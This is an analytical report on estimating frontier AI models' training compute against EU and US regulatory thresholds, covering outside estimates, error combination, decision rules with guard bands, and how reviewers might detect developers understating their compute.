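The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the seven estimates were on the correct side of 10^25 FLOP. The two wrong ones were for the models closest to the threshold, Qwen-2.5 72B and the middle Llama model, and both were too high.

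The largest true value in the test is 3.8 × 10^25, so an estimate near the American threshold of 10^26 extends the curves beyond the models Epoch used to check them.

### Why scores have become a worse guide

Training methods improve, so newer models reach the same score with less compute, and a curve fitted to older models overestimates the compute of newer ones. Epoch therefore used only reference models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It also declined to calculate a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others. The curves can be updated only if developers disclose the compute used to train newer models.

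Reinforcement learning has had a larger effect. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. The figure comes from limited data and varies between benchmarks, but a tenfold error would make the older curves useless near a threshold. Reasoning models also use more compute when answering test questions, which raises their scores without extra training. For these reasons, Epoch doesn't apply the method to models such as o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Erben and colleagues likewise find that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened.

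Distillation has a similar effect, because a student model's score implies a compute total closer to its teacher's. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer used distillation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said its training involved no larger or more expensive model.

All three changes make estimates too high, but a wasteful run can make them too low, since a modest score doesn't prove that a run was small. Epoch points out that Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming the best models from other companies.

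### Epoch's confidence grades

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three grades, each of which stands for a 90% interval. The last column shows how far an estimate has to be from 10^25 FLOP for its whole interval to lie above or below that figure.

| Grade | Interval | Evidence required | Settles the 10^25 question if the estimate is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | Reported values, or a calculation with only a small assumption, such as typical utilization | Below 3.3 × 10^24 or above 3 × 10^25 |
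| Likely | Factor of 10 | Further gaps, such as an unknown number format | Below 10^24 or above 10^26 |
| Speculative | Factor of about 31 | Mostly plausible ranges for unreported facts, such as training time and hardware | Below 3.2 × 10^23 or above 3.1 × 10^26 |

For the American threshold, all the limits in the last column are ten times higher.

A grade covers a model's compute, parameters and dataset size together and reflects whichever is least certain, so the interval for compute alone may be narrower. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 uses different labels ("high-precision", "low-precision" and "speculative") and doesn't attach intervals to them.

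### GPT-4

Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, based on rough estimates of the hardware and training time from second-hand reports. For example, 25,000 A100s running for 90 days at 35% of their 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s would give this total. Soon after GPT-4's release in 2023, *Please Report Your Compute* estimated the total at up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch uses GPT-4 as its example of a speculative estimate in its documentation, but labels the same figure "low-precision" in its list. An uncertainty factor of 31 gives an interval from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26, which includes both the European and the American thresholds. Even a factor of 3 would not settle whether GPT-4 exceeded the European threshold, since the lower end would be 7 × 10^24.

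Epoch's full speculative interval is probably too wide for GPT-4. The upper end would have required about 765,000 A100s for 90 days at the same utilization. The lower end is less compute than the smallest Llama 3 model used, although GPT-4 is older and much more capable. GPT-4's training compute was therefore very probably below 10^26 FLOP and probably above 10^25 FLOP. This narrower range is based on knowledge of the period, not on the interval itself.

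### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, based on its training time, the available hardware, and statements from Elon Musk and the developer, xAI. It was the first model in Epoch's dataset estimated to exceed 10^26 FLOP. Epoch estimates about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 and describes it as the largest known training run.

Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on details about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up training. At the typical utilization of 30–50%, the hardware formula gives 2.6 × 10^26 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP for those hours. Reaching 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take 57% of the 16-bit peak, which is unusually high, though some 8-bit training could explain it.

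The total would fall below 10^26 only if average utilization was under about 11%. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. But even if half the hours went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilization and the other half ran at 40%, the total would be 2.2 × 10^26. The number of hours is less certain, because Epoch calls xAI's public statements "often vague". If the actual number of hours was a third of the estimate, the same mix would give 7 × 10^25.

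Epoch's figures of 310 GWh and $490 million for Grok 4 can't confirm the hours because Epoch calculated both from them.

Grok 4's estimated compute of 5 × 10^26 is above the European threshold even with an uncertainty factor of 31, which puts the lower end at 1.6 × 10^25. Whether it is above the American threshold of 10^26 depends on the estimate's grade. A factor of 3 puts the lower end at 1.7 × 10^26, above the threshold, but a factor of 10 puts it at 5 × 10^25, below it. The same is true of Grok 3. Epoch labels its estimate "high-precision", and if that means a factor of 3, the model passed 10^26.

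### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Estimates for a single model can be far apart, as they are for GPT-4.5. The last two rows assume 40% utilization on H100s, and the last also assumes a price of $2 per hour.

| Evidence | Estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Ten times GPT-4's compute | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days | 1.2 × 10^26 to 5.6 × 10^26 |
| A training cost of $200 million to $500 million | 1.4 × 10^26 to 3.6 × 10^26 |

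The factor of ten in the second row comes from *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, which treats it as known. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes an OpenAI engineer who said the company was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to train across several clusters. That was a goal and doesn't confirm how much compute OpenAI used, and the starting figure for GPT-4 is itself an outside estimate. *Pre-training isn't dead* also compares GPT-4.5 with a curve fitted to Meta's Llama 3 models and finds that it performs at least as well as a tenfold increase in compute would predict.

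The benchmark estimate is the only one below 10^26, and it goes beyond the range Epoch tested. GPT-4.5 therefore probably passed the American threshold of 10^26, but this isn't certain, because the smallest cluster and shortest run in the table would give 9.2 × 10^25 at 30% utilization. It is much clearer that GPT-4.5 passed the European threshold of 10^25, since even the benchmark estimate divided by 5 would be above it.

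Epoch AI argues only that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times more compute for pretraining than for later stages. New reasoning techniques then made extra reinforcement learning at least as useful as extra pretraining. In Epoch's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further. With the new techniques, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on further training would give the same performance.

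This explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch argues that reinforcement learning on a large model needs more experiments, time and high-quality training tasks, and that competitors were pressuring OpenAI to release something soon. OpenAI therefore probably chose a smaller model and scaled up its later training as far as it could.

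The argument is plausible, but it relies on inferences about OpenAI's motives and concludes only that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, without estimating how much it took. If GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-5 was below the American threshold, but if GPT-4.5 took 2.1 × 10^26, GPT-5 could be on either side. Epoch gives no interval for GPT-5, so it is uncertain whether the model crossed either threshold, though a total below 10^25 would be surprising for a leading model of 2025.

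Extrapolating from earlier models or from the growth in OpenAI's budget would have been misleading for GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pretraining if it had continued the trend of previous GPT releases. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025, while the final run for its main model apparently shrank.

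### Outside estimates and later disclosures

No developer of a closed frontier model appears to have published a full compute total after outsiders had estimated it. The measured errors therefore come from models whose compute was already public, and closed models may differ from those. A few partial disclosures allow rougher checks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the most useful case for checking a benchmark-based estimate against training cost. Epoch's estimate from benchmark scores is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and Amodei said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, then at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, the run used between 1.4 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The benchmark estimate would then be between almost exactly right and 2.5 times too high.

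According to Willison (2025), Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, which puts it below the American threshold, and that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. This agrees with Epoch's range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP but doesn't independently confirm it, because Epoch derived the range from Anthropic's comments about the cost.

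Inflection reported using 10^25 FLOP to train Inflection-2, and later said that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. If Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as its predecessor, as Epoch assumes, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 19% more than Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. It is encouraging that the two figures are close, but Inflection may have based its comparison on an outside estimate of GPT-4's compute.

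### The closed models of 2026

Almost no public compute estimates exist for closed frontier models released in 2026. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes none of them, and in September 2026 its summary page still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports finding no reliable compute estimates for recent models.

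Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) contains the only figure in circulation for Mythos. In it, Ryan Greenblatt speculates that the model took around 10^27 FLOP, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute, but he gives no interval or calculation. Epoch AI's median estimate of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 is equivalent to 1.19 million H100s. At 40% utilization over 90 days, 27% of that capacity would perform 10^27 FLOP, 10% would perform 3.7 × 10^26, and under 3% would be enough for 10^26. Mythos was therefore probably above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but Anthropic's total supply doesn't show what share the company used for this model.

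*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that extrapolating the long-term growth in training compute also gives roughly 10^27. This is weak support, since the same kind of extrapolation failed for GPT-5.

Estimates have become scarce partly because developers share so little. In their 2025 study, Erben and colleagues found that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have disclosed details of its training methods or compute use. Benchmark scores used to help, but Epoch's method for estimating compute from them excludes reasoning models, and its reference models are now old. Estimating compute from hardware has also become harder, because developers divide their chips among training, experiments and serving users, and reinforcement learning makes utilization less predictable.

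Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Its list has figures above that level for only two models, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4. Epoch puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but its range for the model starts at 5 × 10^25, so the model may be below the American threshold of 10^26.

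## Combining the estimates and judging the run against a threshold

A reviewer with access to the developer's records can usually reach a much narrower range than an outsider, because several records each provide a separate figure for the same run. The figures rarely match exactly, so the reviewer has to know how far off each could be and whether it is an estimate of the total or only a bound on it.

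| Method | Error factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens, with full logs | 1.05 | Estimate |
| Accelerator-hours, with utilization from chip counters | 1.15 | Estimate |
| Accelerator-hours, with assumed utilization | 1.3 to 1.7 | Estimate |
| Electricity metered for the run alone, known chip | 1.4 to 1.6 | Estimate |
| Cloud bill, dollar total only | 1.8 | Ceiling if the bill may cover other work |
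| Chip inventory or site power, at full peak speed | Often several times too high | Ceiling |
| Benchmark scores | 2.2 on average, sometimes 5 | Estimate |
| Epoch's graded database entries | 3, 10 or 31 | Estimate |

An error factor of 1.3 means the true total probably lies between the estimate divided by 1.3 and the estimate multiplied by 1.3. The calculations below treat each factor as a 90% interval, but only Epoch's grades are defined that way. The other factors are rougher judgments, so the probabilities are rough too.

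A ceiling should never be averaged with the estimates. If an estimate is higher than a ceiling that assumes the chips ran at full peak speed, at least one of the two is wrong. If the estimate is lower, the ceiling gives no reason to change it, however high the ceiling is. A ceiling based on an assumed utilization is less strict, because the chips may have worked faster than the reviewer assumed.

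### How errors combine

The main methods multiply several inputs, so their errors multiply as well. If the hours are 10% too high and the utilization is 20% too high, the total is 32% too high. In the worst case, the combined error factor is the product of the separate ones. Independent errors usually cancel in part, and the combined factor F is then smaller:

ln F = √((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …)

Suppose an invoice gives the hours to within a factor of 1.1, and the reviewer assumes a utilization that could be off by a factor of 1.3. The worst case is a factor of 1.43, but the combined factor is 1.32. Better records of the hours would hardly help, because most of the combined error comes from the utilization. Cutting the error in the hours from 1.1 to 1.02 lowers the combined factor only to 1.30. Replacing the assumed utilization with counter readings accurate to within a factor of 1.1 would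 instead lower it to 1.14.

Total compute is the sum of the compute used in each stage of training, so a small stage can cause most of the uncertainty. If pretraining took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, give or take 5%, and reinforcement learning took 1 × 10^24 FLOP, to within a factor of 3, the total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, with a range of roughly 8.2 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25. Nearly all of that range comes from reinforcement learning, which makes up 11% of the total. A reviewer should therefore look for better reinforcement-learning logs before recounting the pretraining tokens.

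### Averaging two estimates

An estimate that is twice the true value and one that is half of it are equally wrong, so the reviewer should average logarithms. For 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25, this gives 10^25, while an ordinary average gives 1.25 × 10^25. The more precise estimate should also count for more. The usual weight is w = 1 / (ln f)², and the combined result and its error factor are:

ln C = (w₁ × ln C₁ + w₂ × ln C₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

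ln F = 1 / √(w₁ + w₂)

For example, suppose a count from parameters and tokens gives 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP with an error factor of 1.1, and a count from accelerator-hours gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP with an error factor of 1.3. The second estimate is 30% higher, which is within the 32% gap expected from these errors, so the reviewer can reasonably average the two. Giving the first estimate 88% of the weight produces a combined estimate of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP with an error factor of 1.09.

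The second estimate therefore reduced the error only from 1.10 to 1.09, so it is mainly useful as a check. Epoch AI also suggests making both estimates as a sanity check. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* describes the formula as more precise than multiplying chip-days by peak speed.

These formulas assume that the two estimates have independent errors, which they often don't. Suppose a cloud invoice gives the accelerator-hours to within a factor of 1.1, an electricity meter gives them to within 1.15, and the reviewer multiplies both by the same assumed utilization. Each total has an error factor of 1.32 to 1.35. If these errors were independent, combining the totals would reduce the factor to 1.23. Because both totals share the error in utilization, the combined factor is about 1.32, no better than the invoice alone. Combining a token count with a hardware count based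 on the developer's own MFU reduces the error even less, since both depend on the same token count.

### The JRC's comparison of 23 models

Erben and colleagues report a gap of 1.4 between hardware and parameter estimates, based on a regression on 23 models, with a spread of ± 0.68 and an R² of 0.897. R² is the share of the variation in one set of estimates that the other accounts for, and 1 would be a perfect fit.

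This R² is less reassuring than it sounds, because it depends on how much the models differ in size. If the fit used logarithms and the models' compute had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, then even with an R² of 0.897, a single model would typically deviate from the fit by a factor of about 2.1, which would be far too much near a threshold.

The factor of 2 that Erben and colleagues allow between the methods comes from an article by Epoch AI, which compared both on a few models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of no more than 1.7. In a footnote, Epoch AI says only that the estimates "tend to be" within a factor of 2. The larger comparison doesn't fit a strict maximum of 2 very well, because if 0.68 is a standard deviation, a model only one standard deviation above the average would have a gap of 2.08.

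Erben and colleagues set a much higher bar for suspected non-compliance. They would treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence that the provider had broken the rules. This test would catch some gross errors, such as using total instead of active parameters for Trinity Large, which inflates the token-based estimate by a factor of 31. But it would miss the error of using the sparse 8-bit peak for DeepSeek-V3, which made the hardware-based estimate nearly five times the token-based one and put the model on the wrong side of the EU's higher threshold.

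A better alarm would depend on the records. These are the gaps that honest estimates should stay within nine times out of ten, and 999 times out of 1,000:

| Records behind the two counts | Nine in ten | 999 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full token logs and chip counters | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Full token logs, utilization assumed from 30–50% | 1.31 | 1.7 |
| Full token logs, utilization assumed from 20–60% | 1.7 | 2.9 |

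The last column assumes well-behaved errors, but real records contain misprints and wrong units, so large gaps will be more common than it implies. An unexplained gap of a factor of 3 still justifies asking for the logs, but it would be weak grounds for an accusation until the developer has had a chance to explain it.

### Testing the harmonic mean

For the final figure, Erben and colleagues recommend the harmonic mean of the hardware and parameter estimates, which they describe as more robust. For two estimates a and b, it is 2ab / (a + b). The harmonic mean of two different numbers is always closer to the lower one, and this can decide which side of a threshold a model falls on. If the estimates are 7.2 × 10^24 and 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP:

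| Average | Result (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 9.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Geometric mean (average of the logarithms) | 1.02 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Ordinary average | 1.08 × 10^25 | Yes |

Hardware estimates tend to be too high when the hours include idle time or the utilization includes recomputation, which is some reason to favor a lower combined estimate. But a reviewer who knows of such an error should correct it directly. When the hardware figure is already right, the harmonic mean lowers the result for no reason.

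The harmonic mean also makes cheating easier, because it is always less than twice the lower figure. A developer that gets one of its two estimates down to 5 × 10^24 therefore stays below 10^25, whatever the other one is. Suppose the hardware records are accurate and show 3 × 10^25, but the developer reports only a sixth of its tokens, which lowers the parameter estimate to 5 × 10^24. The gap is too small to trigger the tenfold alarm, and the harmonic mean is 8.6 × 10^24. The weighted average of logarithms is a better choice for figures that roughly agree. If they don't, the reviewer should find out why before averaging them.

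### A tenfold disagreement

The largest of the eight examples in the European Commission's guidelines is 370,000 H100-hours at an assumed 50% utilization, which comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission calls it "Model H" and says only that it is a language model with 1 billion parameters.

The figures match Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, a model card that lists 370,000 hours on the same chip. The model has 1.23 billion parameters and Meta pretrained it on up to 9 trillion tokens, so the parameter-based calculation is:

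6 × (1.23 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) = 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This estimate of 6.6 × 10^22 is about a tenth of the Commission's 6.5 × 10^23, a gap slightly smaller than the one the JRC study treats as a warning sign. It also changes the legal result, because it is below the lower European threshold of 10^23, while the Commission's figure is well above it. Model H would become the smallest of the eight examples instead of the largest.

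The assumed utilization explains only part of the gap. At 30%, the hardware estimate falls to 4.0 × 10^23, still six times the estimate from the token count. Closing the gap would require utilization of about 5%, whereas Meta reached 38–43% with Llama 3.1 405B. The token count is also given as "up to", so the true number may be lower, which would widen the gap.

Teacher models are a plausible explanation. Meta trained the small model to imitate the outputs of two larger ones, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and their forward passes take far more operations than the student's training. Passing all 9 trillion tokens through both teachers would take 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than 370,000 H100-hours could supply at the full 16-bit peak, so those hours can't include all of that work. Passing the tokens through only the smaller teacher would take 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which would fit.

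But the model card lists this work separately, in a column for time spent generating teacher outputs, which totals 86,000 hours for the whole family. Adding the 833,000 hours of training gives 919,000, close to the card's overall total of 916,000 for the family. The teachers' hours therefore seem to be in addition to the 370,000, so they are unlikely to be the cause.

A larger model on the same model card provides a better clue. It has 3.21 billion parameters, 2.6 times as many, but took only 460,000 GPU-hours, 24% more. If both models processed 9 trillion tokens, the larger one performed an extra 1.07 × 10^23 FLOP in the extra 90,000 hours, an ordinary utilization of 33%. On this reading, about 314,000 hours in each total didn't depend on model size, and the small model used only about 56,000 hours for arithmetic with its own parameters.

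Two models are too few to establish such a pattern, and we can't tell from the card what those hours were for. They could include fine-tuning, time the chips spent waiting for data, or work on a larger model that Meta pruned, removing some of its parameters to make a smaller one. A mixture of other work and low utilization seems the most likely explanation. Meta could settle the question with its scheduler's job list and throughput log.

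Averaging the two figures would be a mistake, because neither their harmonic mean (1.2 × 10^23 FLOP) nor their geometric mean (2.1 × 10^23 FLOP) corresponds to the compute the chips performed. If the token count on the card is right, the Commission's example overstates the compute used in the main training by a factor of ten. Pruning also complicates the estimate, because the Commission counts the compute behind any inherited weights toward the 10^25 threshold, and the smallest Llama 3 model alone took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. It is unclear whether the narrower rule for the 10^23 threshold also counts the compute behind inherited weights.

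### The EU's 30% margin

The European Commission asks for an estimate that is accurate, in the provider's best judgment, to within 30% "of the reported estimate". If a provider reports R, the true total should therefore lie between 0.7R and 1.3R. The threshold of 10^25 falls inside that range whenever R is between:

10^25 / 1.3 = 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 / 0.7 = 1.43 × 10^25

A reported total below this band means the model is under the threshold, and one above it means the model is over. If the reported total is inside the band, the model could be on either side. For instance, a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 has met the accuracy standard even if the true total is 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. For the lower threshold, the band runs from 7.7 × 10^22 to 1.43 × 10^23.

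If the margin were 30% of the true total, the band would change slightly, running from 7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25.

The margin is a standard for the quality of an estimate and doesn't move the threshold. Nothing in the paragraph that sets it allows a provider with an estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 to subtract 30% and skip the notification. The Commission explains that the margin accounts for the difficulty of making precise estimates, for example before training is complete. After the run, a provider with full logs can estimate much more precisely, so one that still claims a 30% margin should explain why.

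The guidelines also don't say how often a true total may fall outside the margin. That makes a difference, because the chance that a model is above the threshold depends on the whole spread of possible errors. If the errors in the logarithm follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation is ln F / 1.645 for a 90% interval with factor F. For a report of 8 × 10^24 and a factor of 1.3:

- standard deviation: ln 1.3 / 1.645 = 0.159
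- distance to the threshold: ln (10 / 8) = 0.223, or 1.40 standard deviations
- chance that the true total is above 10^25: about 8%

With a factor of 3, the threshold is only a third of a standard deviation away, and the chance rises to about 37%. The same calculation for other reports gives:

| Reported total (FLOP) | Factor 1.1 | Factor 1.3 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 5% | 15% |
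| 8 × 10^24 | Under 0.1% | 8% | 30% | 37% |
| 9.5 × 10^24 | 19% | 37% | 45% | 47% |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 99.9% | 87% | 67% | 61% |

The probabilities in the table apply only if the developer had no reason to prefer one side of the threshold. If several developers report totals just under 10^25 and almost none report totals just over it, the real chance that the run exceeded the threshold is probably higher than the one in the table.

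### Decision rules and guard bands

An inspector who tests waste water for mercury has the same problem when a reading falls close to the legal limit. The international guide to such decisions is JCGM 106, and OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) reproduces its text. (OIML is the International Organization of Legal Metrology.) The guide covers three decision rules:

- Simple acceptance compares the measured value directly with the limit.
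- Guarded acceptance passes an item only if the measured value is below the limit by a set margin, the guard band.
- Guarded rejection fails an item only if the measured value is above the limit by such a margin.

The choice determines who is harmed by measurement errors. ISO/IEC's edition of the guide (2012) calls the risk of accepting an item that should have failed "consumer's risk", and the risk of rejecting one that should have passed "producer's risk". For training compute, the consumer is the public and the producer is the developer. A developer may train a model of any size, so "failing" means only that the extra duties apply.

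The width of the guard band depends on how often the regulator is willing to be wrong. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), a guide from the United Kingdom's accreditation body, gives examples for a single upper limit in which an item passes if the probability of false acceptance is no more than a chosen maximum. With a maximum of 5% and a 90% interval of factor F, the reviewer accepts a model as below the threshold if the estimate is under 10^25 / F, and treats it as above only if the estimate is over 10^25 × F.

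For an error factor of 1.3, the rules work out as follows:

| Rule | Extra duties apply if the estimate is above | Who bears most of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 1.0 × 10^25 | Both sides about equally |
| Guarded acceptance | 7.7 × 10^24 | The developer |
| Guarded rejection | 1.3 × 10^25 | The public |

Under guarded acceptance, a model with a true total of 8.5 × 10^24 would wrongly get the extra duties about 73% of the time, while under guarded rejection, a model with a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 would wrongly avoid them about 69% of the time. If the regulator tolerates only a 1% chance of false acceptance, the limit for guarded acceptance falls to 6.9 × 10^24, and at 20% it rises to 8.7 × 10^24.

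A regulator can use different rules for different decisions. Guarded acceptance is a sensible rule for deciding which models to look at again, because providing more records takes a developer little work. A fine for failing to notify is far more serious and calls for guarded rejection. With an error factor of 1.3, the regulator would take no further action if the estimate is below 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP, request better records if it is between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, and treat the model as over the threshold if it is higher.

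Better records shrink the middle zone. With complete logs and an error factor of 1.05, it runs only from 9.5 × 10^24 to 1.05 × 10^25. With a factor of 3, it runs from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25, and a regulator relying only on public evidence would have to leave most leading models of the past few years undecided. A developer close to the threshold therefore has good reason to keep full logs, as long as the regulator doesn't treat missing logs as proof that the run was below it.

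A guard band covers only measurement error. If two counting rules put the model on different sides of the threshold, a wider band won't help, and the reviewer has to decide which rule applies.

### Comparing the run with an approved plan

Sometimes the relevant limit is a figure approved before the run, such as a forecast in a notification, a compute budget from the company's board or a cap in a future international agreement. The planned total depends on the planned number of chips, their expected utilization and a range of durations. The reviewer should compare the run with each of these assumptions, and should use the longest planned duration before calling anything an overrun.

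Suppose the plan was to train on 4,000 H100s at 40% utilization for 60 to 70 days. That gives 8.2 × 10^24 to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's higher threshold. The run then took 70 days and reached 43% utilization because the engineers had improved the software. The total was 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold and 7.5% above the plan's maximum, even though the run used no more chips or days than planned.

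A hardware count with an error factor of 1.15 is too imprecise to establish an overrun of 7.5%, but a token count with an error factor of 1.05 is probably precise enough. It helps to use the same formula for the plan and the reconstruction, because errors such as ignoring attention then largely cancel, although they don't cancel in a comparison with the legal threshold.

Many overruns have innocent causes, and some of them don't increase the training compute at all:

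| Cause | Accelerator-hours | Tokens in the log | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower utilization than planned | Up | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Recomputation switched on to save memory | Up | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Discarded branch included in the hours | Up | Unchanged | Unchanged under most rules |
| Higher utilization over the same period | Unchanged | Up | Up |
| Run extended because the model was still improving | Up | Up | Up |
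| Long-context or reinforcement-learning stage added later | Up | Up, perhaps in a separate log | Up |

The causes in the first three rows explain a high hardware figure without any extra training, so the reviewer should check the token count before raising the matter. The causes in the last three rows mean the developer did more training than it had planned. Under EU law, a total above 10^25 requires a notification, even though the developer may have had good reasons for the extra training.

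The reviewer should also ask why a run ended well below its plan. The developer may have stopped early because the results were disappointing, or it may have moved the later stages into a separate job that the reviewer hasn't seen.

### The limits of agreement

Close agreement between records is good evidence against honest mistakes but much weaker evidence against fraud, because a developer can change all its records by the same factor. Suppose a run took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 11.2 million H100-hours at 40% utilization. The developer deletes half the steps from the training log and relabels half the hours as experiments. The estimates from tokens and from hours are now both 8 × 10^24 FLOP, so their ratio is 1.0.

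Outside records may not expose this, because the cloud bill and the electricity meter still show about 11.2 million hours and the invented experiments account for the difference. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. That could catch a tenfold understatement, but a twofold one is within the benchmark method's average error.

The two counts can also agree because both leave out the same compute. If the developer ran reinforcement learning on another company's cluster and gave the reviewer neither the tokens nor the hours, nothing in the remaining records will reveal the omission.

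Independent measurement on the chips would help, but it isn't available yet. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews the EU, US and UK approaches and finds that none has an independent technical way to check reported compute. The H100's performance counters were designed for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop tamper-resistant metering, and that it would take another 4 years to become widespread.

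Until then, a reviewer who suspects consistent falsification needs evidence that the developer can't easily adjust. Rerunning a sample of the supposed experiments might show that they continue from the main run's checkpoints. Engineers who worked on the run would also know how long it lasted. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for employees of developers and cloud companies to report violations. They note that the AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower directive to such reports.
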